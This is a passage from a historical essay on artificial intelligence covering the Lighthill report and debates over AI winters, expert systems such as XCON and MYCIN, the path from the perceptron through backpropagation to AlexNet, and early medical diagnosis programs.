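Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, accepted the three categories but thought B should stand for basic research into what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He doubted that automation or brain modelling could flourish without it. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, complained in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many people he had consulted but cited no papers. Lighthill had spent about two months on the report and, according to Agar, charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, by contrast, largely agreed with Lighthill.

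Sutherland had the better argument about categories, because a field can have its own scientific question even if no industry needs the answer. But neither he nor McCarthy could point to a general-purpose program that worked outside a toy world.

The effects in Britain were serious. A later introduction to the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, until a new government programme followed a meeting in September 1982. Effects elsewhere are much harder to establish. American funding was changing for other reasons. ARPA, which paid for most AI research, had been giving a few favoured laboratories large sums with little review. In 1973 Congress, concerned about the military's influence on universities, barred it from funding work without a direct military purpose. The agency, renamed DARPA, attached more conditions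 to its grants.

### Haigh's case against a first AI winter

In the usual account, Lighthill's report and the new American rules brought on a first AI winter, after researchers had promised too much for years. Haigh thinks this winter never happened, and that online summaries such as Wikipedia's have done more than historians to establish the story.

His best evidence is that membership of the AI group SIGART grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, doubling about every three and a third years. This was slightly faster than in the four years before the report. Its parent body, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. In Google's count of words in books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, a period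 most histories treat as a golden age.

Haigh suggests that the story of an AI winter comes from the people who wrote the memoirs. MIT, Stanford and a few other places had received most of ARPA's money, so they felt any cut most. Researchers at dozens of smaller sites had never received such grants.

These counts are good evidence that the number of people interested in AI did not fall, but they don't measure funding. Joining SIGART was cheap, so people could join even while laboratories were losing grants. The counts are also weak evidence about Britain, since the ACM is based in the United States. Haigh seems to be right that there was no general collapse across the United States as a whole. But a researcher at Edinburgh in 1975 would have had good reason to use the word "winter", although nobody was yet using it for AI.

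### How an expert system works

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped to build Dendral, drew much the same lesson from it as Lighthill had. Programs worked when they contained detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Lighthill saw this as a setback for AI, while Feigenbaum saw it as a method for building programs that worked.

An expert system keeps its knowledge as IF–THEN rules, separate from the general program that applies them. Here is a system with two rules for checking orders for computers:

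- Rule 1: IF the order includes a disk drive and no disk controller, THEN add a disk controller.
- Rule 2: IF the order includes a disk controller and the cabinets have no free slot for it, THEN add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a processor, a disk drive and one cabinet that the processor fills. The program checks both rules against the order. Only rule 1 matches, so it adds a controller. It checks the rules again, and now rule 2 matches, so it adds a second cabinet. After that neither rule matches, and the program stops. Nobody wrote a rule that a disk drive can require another cabinet. The program derived this by chaining the two rules, and it can print the chain to show why it added the cabinet.

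Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, turned the answers into rules and ran the system on test cases. When it made a mistake, they traced its reasoning back to the faulty rule and returned to the expert. Feigenbaum's group used this method to build MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections, and then removed its medical rules to leave an empty "shell" for other subjects. Feigenbaum maintained that a system with a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

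The two rules above also have a typical weakness. If the customer wants the drive as a spare, the controller and the cabinet are both a waste of money, but nothing in the rules shows that they don't apply to spares. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) noted that expert systems mostly held ready-made tactics instead of first principles and often did not indicate where their knowledge ended.

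### XCON

The most famous expert system, R1, later called XCON, configured orders for DEC's VAX computers. Customers chose parts from a catalogue of about 400, so almost every order was unique. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where its 90 or so components should go. DEC had tried several times to write an ordinary program for this and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote R1, took on the problem in December 1978.

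In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes building a first version with about 250 rules in three months of work. It handled simple orders correctly, and he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules. The unusual cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic job, much as Bar-Hillel had expected the last few ambiguous words in a translation to take most of the effort. (Haigh puts the initial release at 480 rules. This matches neither of McDermott's early counts, but it is close to the 500 or so left after his team rewrote the program in 1980.)

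XCON avoided the combinatorial explosion almost completely. A typical order took about 1,000 steps with an average of three options at each, which makes roughly 10^477 possible paths. But McDermott found that if the program placed the parts in the right order, it never had to undo a step. The rules contained enough knowledge to pick the correct option every time, so the program didn't need to search. Few tasks can be done this way. McDermott also thought he had been lucky in his choice of computer. He had nearly started with DEC's older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many parts and vaguer rules for combining them, and he believed that if he had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

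Before putting XCON to work, DEC had six experts check its results on 50 real orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and most too detailed for a human configurer to have considered. In regular use from May to December 1980, factories reported problems with about 40% of orders, although people had expected at least 90% to be right. About two-fifths of the reports came from typing errors or from staff who had misunderstood the output. The rest came from faults in the program's rules or parts data, which affected roughly a quarter of all orders. Fifty orders had been too few to show the variety of what customers bought.

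The factories also had an unforeseen complaint about incomplete orders, which made up about a fifth of the total. XCON added the missing parts, as its designers intended, but the factories' practice was to build what they could and ask the customer whether the leftover parts were spares. McDermott's team had to add about 50 rules so that the program would configure these orders both ways.

The program improved, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, which also reports savings of $25 million a year. Haigh reports that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million for XCON and a related system combined. Both figures are approximate because they rely on DEC's estimates of what it would otherwise have spent.

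Keeping XCON up to date became a large job. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or around 60 a week. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was developing a new rule language in which to rewrite it completely. By 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Even at $100,000 each, they would have cost about $6 million a year, far less than the claimed savings. XCON was probably a good investment for DEC throughout, but a company with fewer or simpler orders could not have justified a staff of that size.

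### The boom of the 1980s

Nearly every article and textbook on expert systems in the 1980s used XCON as its example, and businesses noticed. Start-ups sold expert system shells, consulting and costly workstations designed for Lisp, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Feigenbaum co-founded three companies. Peter Hart, who left research to start another company, recalled new ones forming at "what seemed like one a week".

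In 1982, the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build a new kind of computer that would reason with logic and communicate with people in ordinary language. Feigenbaum responded by campaigning for a national programme in the United States, warning that Japan would overtake American computing as it had American television manufacturing. Britain also responded by launching the Alvey programme, and the European Community by launching ESPRIT.

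The United States responded in 1983 with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. Its planners assumed that the existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and needed only faster hardware. So DARPA paid for better chips and parallel computers, as well as military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. This was a bet that symbolic AI was on the flat part of its curve and would advance much faster with more computing power. Hardware did improve enormously, but people still had to write and maintain the rules, which was the main expense of an expert system.

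Douglas Lenat took a different approach with Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia". He agreed that narrow rules made programs brittle, and proposed to fix this by entering the everyday knowledge that people never bother to write down. Bar-Hillel had dismissed the idea of such an encyclopedia in 1960. Lenat estimated that building one would take about 2,000 person-years. He expected the system would then know enough to learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

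Lenat was describing a usefulness threshold that the project had to reach before progress would suddenly become easy. Until then, it would look like endless typing. An outsider could not have told in 1990 whether he was wrong or merely early, since he predicted little benefit before the threshold. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules under a private company that still develops and licenses it, but progress has not suddenly become easy. One reason, according to Haigh, is that a single consistent body of knowledge proved impossible to build.

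### The 1984 panel

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its annual meeting on whether the boom could last. Some accounts credit its warning of an "AI winter" to Roger Schank of Yale and to Minsky, who was not on the panel. The published text, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), attributes the words to Drew McDermott, also of Yale, who chaired the discussion.

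Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years ahead: the Strategic Computing Initiative fails, Japan abandons the Fifth Generation, every start-up goes under, and researchers rename their projects to hide any connection to AI. He said that "some" already called this the AI winter, but that he did not think it very likely, "nor even a milder version of it".

Schank was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to senior people at the Pentagon. Start-ups were also drawing researchers away from the unsolved problems. John McDermott, XCON's designer, disagreed. He argued that customers who expected too much would become better informed and would keep paying as long as a fair share of the systems proved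 helpful. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA predicted a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would continue and probably increase.

Someone in the audience asked for examples of successful expert systems other than XCON and added, "I don't see any." John McDermott named several, including a drilling adviser and some newer programs at DEC, but admitted that he did not know how much the ones outside DEC were used or how much money they saved. Four years after XCON went into use, the case for the expert systems industry still depended heavily on it.

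### The winter after 1987

At the end of 1987 DARPA dropped its autonomous land vehicle, the flagship of Strategic Computing, and its managers moved on to high-performance numerical computing. Budget cuts and disappointing results both contributed. DARPA's speech recognition research, by contrast, had gone well. The market for expert system software was failing at about the same time. The Fifth Generation project lasted until 1992 and built working parallel computers for logic programming, but few people outside the project used them.

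Schank came closest to explaining what went wrong with expert systems in business. Most companies could not develop the skills to use them well. They had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but then had to hire even scarcer experts to maintain it. I have not found equally good evidence for his idea that disappointed executives turned the Pentagon against AI.

 Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to its own projects and budgets.

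The word counts that had kept rising in the 1970s fell during this winter. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak of the 1980s, and mentions of "expert systems" had fallen even faster. No AI researcher won a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, between 1995 and 2010. But Drew McDermott's worst case did not fully come true. AI became a standard part of computer science degrees around 1990, and in South Korea funding and publications rose during the same years.

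### Why the payoff came first

Researchers improved speech recognition systems for decades before many people could use them. By contrast, the expert system XCON was in daily use thirteen months after McDermott first visited DEC. The expert systems industry shrank later, when companies tried to repeat XCON's success.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas, led to impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with university connections. Oracle and its competitors then turned relational databases into products that nearly every large company uses. Hype alone does not explain why expert systems fared worse. A database company can sell the same program to a bank and an airline, but an expert system needs a new set of rules for each job, and somebody has to keep revising them.

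Expert systems also became more expensive because they depended on the time of skilled people, and the boom made AI specialists scarcer and raised their wages. Speech recognition, by contrast, depended on computing, which kept getting cheaper. XCON became useful enough for one job, but that did little to bring expert systems closer to being useful for the next.

An investor in 1985 who believed AI was at the start of an exponential would have been right to expect very capable machines eventually, but would still have lost money on expert systems. The breakthroughs of the 2010s came mostly from neural networks, which researchers had been developing under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. The standard textbooks of the boom years barely covered neural networks. Patrick Winston left them out of his, and Elaine Rich wrote two sentences in her 1983 textbook about learning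 programs that start from a random network, explaining that "none of them have met with any degree of success".

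## Neural networks from the perceptron to AlexNet

When Elaine Rich dismissed learning networks in 1983, researchers had been building them for about 25 years. The best known was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. By the 1990s, banks were using later networks based on it to read checks, but most computer scientists ignored such networks until 2012, when one called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin.

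### The perceptron

Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight output units. Fixed, random wiring linked each association unit to as many as 40 sensors. The machine learned only by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections from the association units to the outputs. Small motors turned a dial for each weight, and the machine filled a room.

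An output unit adds up the weights of its active connections and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. During training, a person shows the machine a pattern and compares each output o with the correct answer t, where both are 0 or 1. Each weight w then changes according to the rule

new w = old w + η(t − o)v

where v is the signal on that connection and η is a small constant. If the unit stayed off when it should have fired, its active connections get stronger. If it fired wrongly, they get weaker. In 1960 Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights gives the right answer for every example, this procedure will find such a set in a finite number of steps.

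The perceptron was publicised before the machine itself was built. In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funded the project, demonstrated a simulation on an IBM computer. It classified 100 squares by whether they were on the left or the right of a field, and was correct 97 times. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Rosenblatt predicted that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names and, after one more difficult step, translate speech.

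Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical work. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) notes that his 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems. One weakness was that the perceptron judged two shapes to be similar only if they covered much the same part of its retina. It could learn to tell left from right, but it could not have told squares from triangles of the same size scattered over both sides. Rosenblatt blamed the newspapers for the hype, comparing them to "a pack of happy bloodhounds", although he himself had written that the perceptron was capable of original ideas. His forecast was not absurd, since phones now recognise faces and translate speech, but the perceptron's ability to tell left from right was not evidence for it.

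### The exclusive-or proof

The exclusive-or of two inputs is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose that a single unit with weights w1 and w2 and threshold θ takes the two inputs directly, and fires when w1x1 + w2x2 > θ. To compute exclusive-or it must meet four conditions:

- For inputs 0 and 0 it stays off, so 0 ≤ θ.
- For inputs 1 and 0 it fires, so w1 > θ.
- For inputs 0 and 1 it fires, so w2 > θ.
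- For inputs 1 and 1 it stays off, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Because θ is not negative, 2θ is at least as large as θ, so w1 + w2 > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so there are no suitable weights for training to find.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. Each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. When one input is active, the output unit receives 1 and fires. When both are active, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

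Researchers call such in-between units hidden units. J. K. Hawkins described both the problem and this way around it in a 1961 review, but added that nobody had a general method for training hidden units. Rosenblatt's rule needs a correct answer for every unit it adjusts, and the training examples supply answers only for the output units.

### What Minsky and Papert showed

Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They studied machines like Rosenblatt's, in which each association unit is connected to only part of the retina. They proved that such a machine cannot determine whether the number of active points is odd or even unless at least one association unit is connected to the entire retina. On a retina with only two points, this is the exclusive-or problem.

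They also asked whether a perceptron could tell if a figure is in one piece. One example is a long figure whose left and right ends can each be drawn in two ways. It starts in two pieces, and redrawing either end joins them, but redrawing both leaves two pieces again. If no association unit can see both ends, redrawing the left end adds the same amount to the total whatever is at the right end. For the perceptron to recognize the joined figures, each change alone must push the total over the threshold. Both changes together then push it higher still, so the perceptron wrongly reports a single piece. An ordinary computer program can solve both problems easily.

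Minsky and Papert wrote very little in *Perceptrons* about networks with more than one trainable layer. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called for research to confirm or reject it. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert protested that the book had shown much less, and that more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do. He also admitted to "some hostility", and to having wanted to stop neural network projects from using up research money.

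The book could not have started the decline, because two of the three main American groups had already left the field. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had a training rule for networks with one layer and spent years looking for one that worked on two. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He moved on to filters for antennas and telephone lines, where the one-layer rule worked well. The group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and built a robot with symbolic AI instead.

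Olazaran treats the dispute as a struggle for allies and funding, and argues that nothing in the critics' case made their victory inevitable. That is fair of the "sterile" remark, which was a guess that turned out to be wrong. But Widrow's group stopped mainly because its own experiments had failed. Minsky's arguments had been circulating since the late 1950s and may have made it harder to raise money for another attempt.

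Rosenblatt carried on with small grants. Marvin Denicoff of ONR recalled that his agency could offer about $40,000 or $50,000 at a time, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. He also recalled that Rosenblatt never persuaded ARPA to support him. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

### Backpropagation

The missing training method was backpropagation. It works out how much each weight in a network contributed to the error, including the weights that lead into hidden units, then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

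First the units need a smoother response. A perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect, and the error gives no hint of which way to go. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used units whose output rises gradually along an S-shaped curve. If unit j receives a total input xj, its output is

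yj = 1 / (1 + e^(−xj))

The network's error E is half the sum of (yj − dj)² over the output units, where dj is the desired output. Training repeats four steps:

1. Feed in an example and calculate the output of every unit, layer by layer.
2. For each output unit, calculate δj = (yj − dj) · yj(1 − yj). This is the rate at which the error rises as the unit's total input rises.
3. Work backwards. For each hidden unit i, multiply the δ of every unit it feeds by the weight of the connection to that unit, and add up the results. Then multiply the sum by yi(1 − yi) to get δi.
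4. Change the weight from unit i to unit j by −ε · δj · yi, where ε is a small step size.

Suppose an output unit gives 0.8 when it should give 0, and a hidden unit with output 0.6 feeds into it through a weight of 2. The output unit's δ is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. The hidden unit's δ is 0.128 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.061. With a step size of 0.5, the weight of 2 falls to about 1.96, and the weight from an input of 1 into the hidden unit falls by about 0.03. Both changes push the output towards 0. One backward pass finds the changes for every weight and takes roughly as much computation as one forward pass. Testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each.

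#### Earlier versions

Control engineers had described the same basic calculation in the early 1960s for problems unrelated to neural networks. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, rediscovered it around 1970 and wanted to use it to train neural networks. He told Olazaran that he took the idea to Minsky as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky found it unpromising. Minsky, who also remembered Werbos, called the idea "certainly trivial" and said that learning was slow and would probably get stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. Harvard eventually accepted a thesis in which Werbos applied the method to political forecasting.

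Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos when he worked on backpropagation. The 1986 paper credits David Parker and Yann LeCun with finding variants independently.

#### The 1986 experiments

Rumelhart and colleagues made backpropagation popular by showing what hidden units could learn. One network with only two hidden units learned to tell whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns. Inputs at equal distances from the centre had equal and opposite weights, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled out.

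Another network learned facts about two families, one English and one Italian, whose trees had the same shape. Its task was to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt…" with the right name. The researchers trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. One hidden unit came to distinguish the English from the Italians and another came to represent a person's generation, although neither was labelled in the training data.

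The paper also reported that networks very rarely got stuck in a bad local minimum, and that adding a few connections usually solved the problem when they did. Minsky's other complaint, about speed, was better founded. Papert noted that a network in another experiment of the period needed 2,232 training cycles to learn exclusive-or, which has only four cases.

### Reading checks

Yann LeCun spent a year with Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and joined Bell Laboratories in 1988. There he worked on recognizing handwritten digits, at first with examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read ZIP codes. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes his group's best-known network, LeNet-5, in detail.

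LeNet-5 is a convolutional network. Each unit in its first layer takes input from a five-by-five-pixel patch of the image, and the units are arranged in six sheets that each cover the whole image. All the units in a sheet share 25 weights and a bias, so they detect the same feature, such as an edge, in different places. With sharing, the first layer's 122,304 connections need only 156 adjustable numbers, and the whole network's 345,308 connections need about 60,000. Sharing also removes much of the perceptron's trouble with position, because when a shape moves across the image, other units with the same weights detect it.

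The check reader combined this network with programs that found the amount on the check, cut it into characters and threw out impossible readings. In a test on 646 machine-printed business checks, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17% as too uncertain. The previous system had also got 1% wrong but had rejected 31%. Banks could tolerate the rejections because people could read those checks, whereas undetected mistakes would have been much more costly. Several American banks began using the check reader in June 1996. By 1998 it was reading millions of checks a day, and at one point, according to Cade Metz, it read more than a tenth of all checks deposited in the United States.

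The same approach did badly on larger and more complicated pictures. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* attributes this to a lack of computing power and labelled images. Sharing weights limits how many there are to learn, but the computer must still apply them at every position in the image. LeNet-5 took in 1,024 pixel values, whereas a small colour photograph, 224 pixels on a side, has about 150,000. There are also only ten digits, usually on a plain background, while a photograph of a dog may show any breed from any angle, partly hidden, so a network needs far more examples to learn what dogs have in common.

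### Work under other names

Neural networks went out of fashion twice, first in the 1960s and again in the late 1990s. Widrow's group had called its basic unit the "adaline", for "adaptive linear neuron", but changed the last word to "element" once neural networks became unpopular.

Engineering schools did much of the work that the AI textbooks of the 1980s left out, calling it pattern recognition or machine learning, and psychology departments did some of it. The break between this work and AI was so complete that people thought neural networks were new when they returned. Thomas Haigh recalls in Communications of the ACM that as a student in 1994 he interviewed the head of Manchester University's AI group, who named neural networks as the most recent of the field's few "islands of success". The textbook that became standard, published the next year, gave them one of its 27 chapters.

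That revival faded too. By the 2000s many researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. Training one is a problem with a single best solution, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the method has a well-developed theory. It often did well with a few thousand examples, which was all that many researchers had. Timothy Lee, who wrote the Understanding AI article, took an AI course at Princeton in the autumn of 2008 and got the impression that neural networks were "a backwater". A reader who had spent more than thirty years in symbolic AI commented that he had never thought neural networks could do more than recognise characters.

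The unpopularity of neural networks affected researchers' careers. Hinton worked at four institutions in Britain and the United States between 1976 and 1986 because he had trouble finding one that wanted his research. Publishing was also difficult. As late as 2012, LeCun withdrew a paper from a leading computer vision conference and complained to the organisers that the reviewers did not understand this kind of work.

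Canada was more welcoming. Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' involvement in the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" missile defence programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supported him there, and from 2004 it also paid for a programme he directed that regularly brought together LeCun, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and others. The money was modest, but it helped a scattered group keep working on a subject that few others would fund. The images and chips the group needed came from people who were not thinking about neural networks.

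### ImageNet and AlexNet

Fei-Fei Li became a professor at Princeton in January 2007. As a doctoral student she had collected 9,000 labelled pictures in 101 categories and found that recognition programs did better with larger and more varied collections. She now wanted a collection that covered nearly every kind of object people encounter. She took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and planned to find pictures with Google and pay students to check them.

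Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. They finished in two years by hiring people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the finished ImageNet collection. A mentor had told Li that she had "taken this idea way too far", and many colleagues doubted that the programs of the day could benefit from so much data. When she presented ImageNet at a conference in 2009, the organisers gave her a poster slot instead of a talk.

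To attract attention, Li started an annual contest with 1,000 categories and 1.4 million images, about 1.2 million of them for training. The usual measure was top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the correct label was among a program's five best guesses. A support vector machine won in 2010, but it did only slightly better than existing work. Another won in 2011 with a barely higher score, and fewer teams entered. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

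In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a convolutional network, in the ImageNet competition. Its top-5 accuracy was 85%, ten percentage points higher than the 2011 winner's. The runner-up in 2012 scored about 74%, so the other methods had hardly improved. Li was astonished, because she and most of her colleagues had thought of the neural network as a "dusty artifact encased in glass". Within months, Google paid $44 million for the company the three had founded.

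The team trained AlexNet on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that Nvidia made for video games. A game has to calculate the colours of many parts of the screen at once, so a GPU contains hundreds of small processors that work side by side. The calculations for a neural network layer can be divided in the same way. In 2006 Nvidia had announced CUDA, software that let scientists use its chips for other work, but few wanted it, and downloads fell for three years after 2009. Hinton's group used CUDA for speech recognition in 2009. He told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia's cards, but the company refused when he then asked for a free one.

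### How much was new

Understanding AI describes AlexNet as very similar in design to LeCun's networks of the 1990s, only far larger:

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | AlexNet (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable weights | about 60,000 | about 60 million |
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
| Values per image | 1,024 | about 150,000 |
| Training images | 500,000 characters (check reader) | about 1.2 million photographs |
| Categories | 95 characters (check reader) | 1,000 kinds of object |

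The number of training images rose less than threefold, but each contained about 150 times as much data. Training took five or six days. Understanding AI estimates that the GPUs were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor, which would therefore have needed years.

AlexNet used some methods that LeNet-5 had not. Older units used an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends, so the correction that reaches the earlier layers can shrink almost to nothing. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative total and the total itself for a positive one, which made training about six times faster in a small trial. The team also switched off a random half of the units in some layers for each training example, a technique called dropout, to make it harder for the network to memorise its training images. Both changes helped, but neither would have made a network of LeNet-5's size competitive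 in the ImageNet contest.

### Whether the believers were right

Hinton had defended neural networks for decades, and AlexNet's victory is often told as proof that he was right and his critics wrong. Another reader of Lee's article argued instead that the conventional wisdom had been correct, because the parts of AlexNet didn't work until somebody combined them.

The contest results partly support him. Teams that used support vector machines had the same images for three years and made little progress, so more data was not enough without a method that could use it. LeCun had most of the method in the 1990s but could not make it work on large photographs without the data and the chips.

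But the believers had also said what neural networks still needed. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues wrote that recognition systems would rely more on learning, and get better at it, as training data became plentiful, computers got faster and researchers understood the algorithms better. They gave no date, and it took another fourteen years, but the forecast was correct for the reasons they gave. Rosenblatt had much less basis for his 1958 forecast, because he did not know how to train the networks it would require. The sceptics of 2008 were right that neural networks could not yet recognise objects in photographs, but wrong to think this would not change. Readers of *Perceptrons* had made a similar mistake when they took a proof about single-layer networks to apply to multilayer networks too.

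A lack of suitable data and hardware explains the second slow period better than the first. Papert told Olazaran that anyone could have run the experiments of 1986 on the computers of the 1960s without much funding. If he was right, the main obstacle before 1986 was the lack of a training method, and Werbos had one by the early 1970s. More interest in Werbos's work might have brought the revival forward by ten years. It would not have produced AlexNet in 2002, because Li's labelled images and Nvidia's cheap, programmable chips did not yet exist.

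The contest scores barely moved for two years and then jumped, so they do not look like the early part of an exponential either. Network size fits better, since it grew from 60,000 weights to 60 million in fourteen years. That is an average of one doubling about every seventeen months, close to the eighteen months usually given for computing power. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that the steady growth was in the hardware.

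None of this would have helped a funding agency much at the time. Hinton's persistence looks wise because AlexNet worked, but in 2008 it would have been hard to distinguish from Douglas Lenat's persistence with Cyc. Denicoff, who funded research for decades at ONR, told Olazaran that he had lost count of the scientists who said they would have succeeded with one more year or another million dollars.

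## Medical diagnosis by computer

In 1979 a computer program outscored Stanford specialists at choosing drugs for meningitis, but no hospital ever used it routinely. Neural networks later learned to read eye photographs and X-rays about as well as doctors, but most were slow to reach patients. The reasons were partly technical and partly to do with how hospitals work.

### MYCIN's blinded test

By the late 1970s MYCIN, the expert system for blood infections from Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, also covered meningitis. Meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, can kill quickly, so doctors often have to choose drugs before the laboratory identifies the microbe.

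*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a test in which a physician who did not know the program's rules for meningitis picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital. Seven Stanford doctors, a medical student and MYCIN each prescribed treatment based on a written summary of each case. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a program.

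| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases approved by most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
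| Faculty member 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN outscored the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. With only ten cases, the result is good evidence that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists, but not that it did better. The judges also disagreed a great deal. In one case MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as four of the judges would have done. The other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the program's choice unacceptable.

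The program's main advantage was that it always checked for rare diseases. Five of the human prescribers missed a case of tuberculous meningitis, one clue to which was that the patient had had symptoms for a week before admission. The doctors at the county hospital also covered every microbe, but mostly by giving several drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, six of which needed at most one drug.

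### Why hospitals did not use it

With the written summaries, nobody had to enter a patient's details into the computer. On a ward, a doctor would have had to type answers to MYCIN's questions one at a time. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, which records a session from 1978, begins with instructions for ending each answer with the return key and deleting mistyped words. A session could take half an hour. The program had no connection to hospital records, so somebody also had to copy in the laboratory results.

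Access to a computer was another problem. MYCIN ran on a large shared machine, and a doctor elsewhere needed a terminal and a telephone line to reach it. The program also covered only a few kinds of infection, so a doctor had to suspect one of them before a session was worth starting, and it was usually easier to phone a colleague.

Nobody had settled who would be responsible if MYCIN's advice harmed a patient. Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications among the questions still to answer, along with cost and whether practising doctors would accept the program. No hospital got far enough with MYCIN to test whether the law would have stopped its use, though people sometimes blame the law for its fate. The lack of a link to patient records looks like the more basic obstacle, because advice would have been slow to get even if it were free and legally safe.

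Other diagnostic programs of the time had a different problem. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces programs that could choose questions and tests at an expert's level back to work on kidney disease in 1968. It attributes the limited use of such programs largely to the effort of getting specialists to supply detailed probabilities connecting each finding with each disease. Neural networks removed much of this technical obstacle for images, because they can learn from pictures that doctors have labelled.

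### Eye screening in the laboratory and in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the damage early. Screening programmes therefore photograph the back of each patient's eyes and have a trained person grade the pictures.

In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google described in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* a neural network trained on about 128,000 retinal photographs to detect diabetic eye disease. They tested it on nearly 10,000 other photographs, using the majority opinion of a panel of eye doctors as the correct answer. At one setting it caught 90.3% of the cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared 98.1% of the rest.

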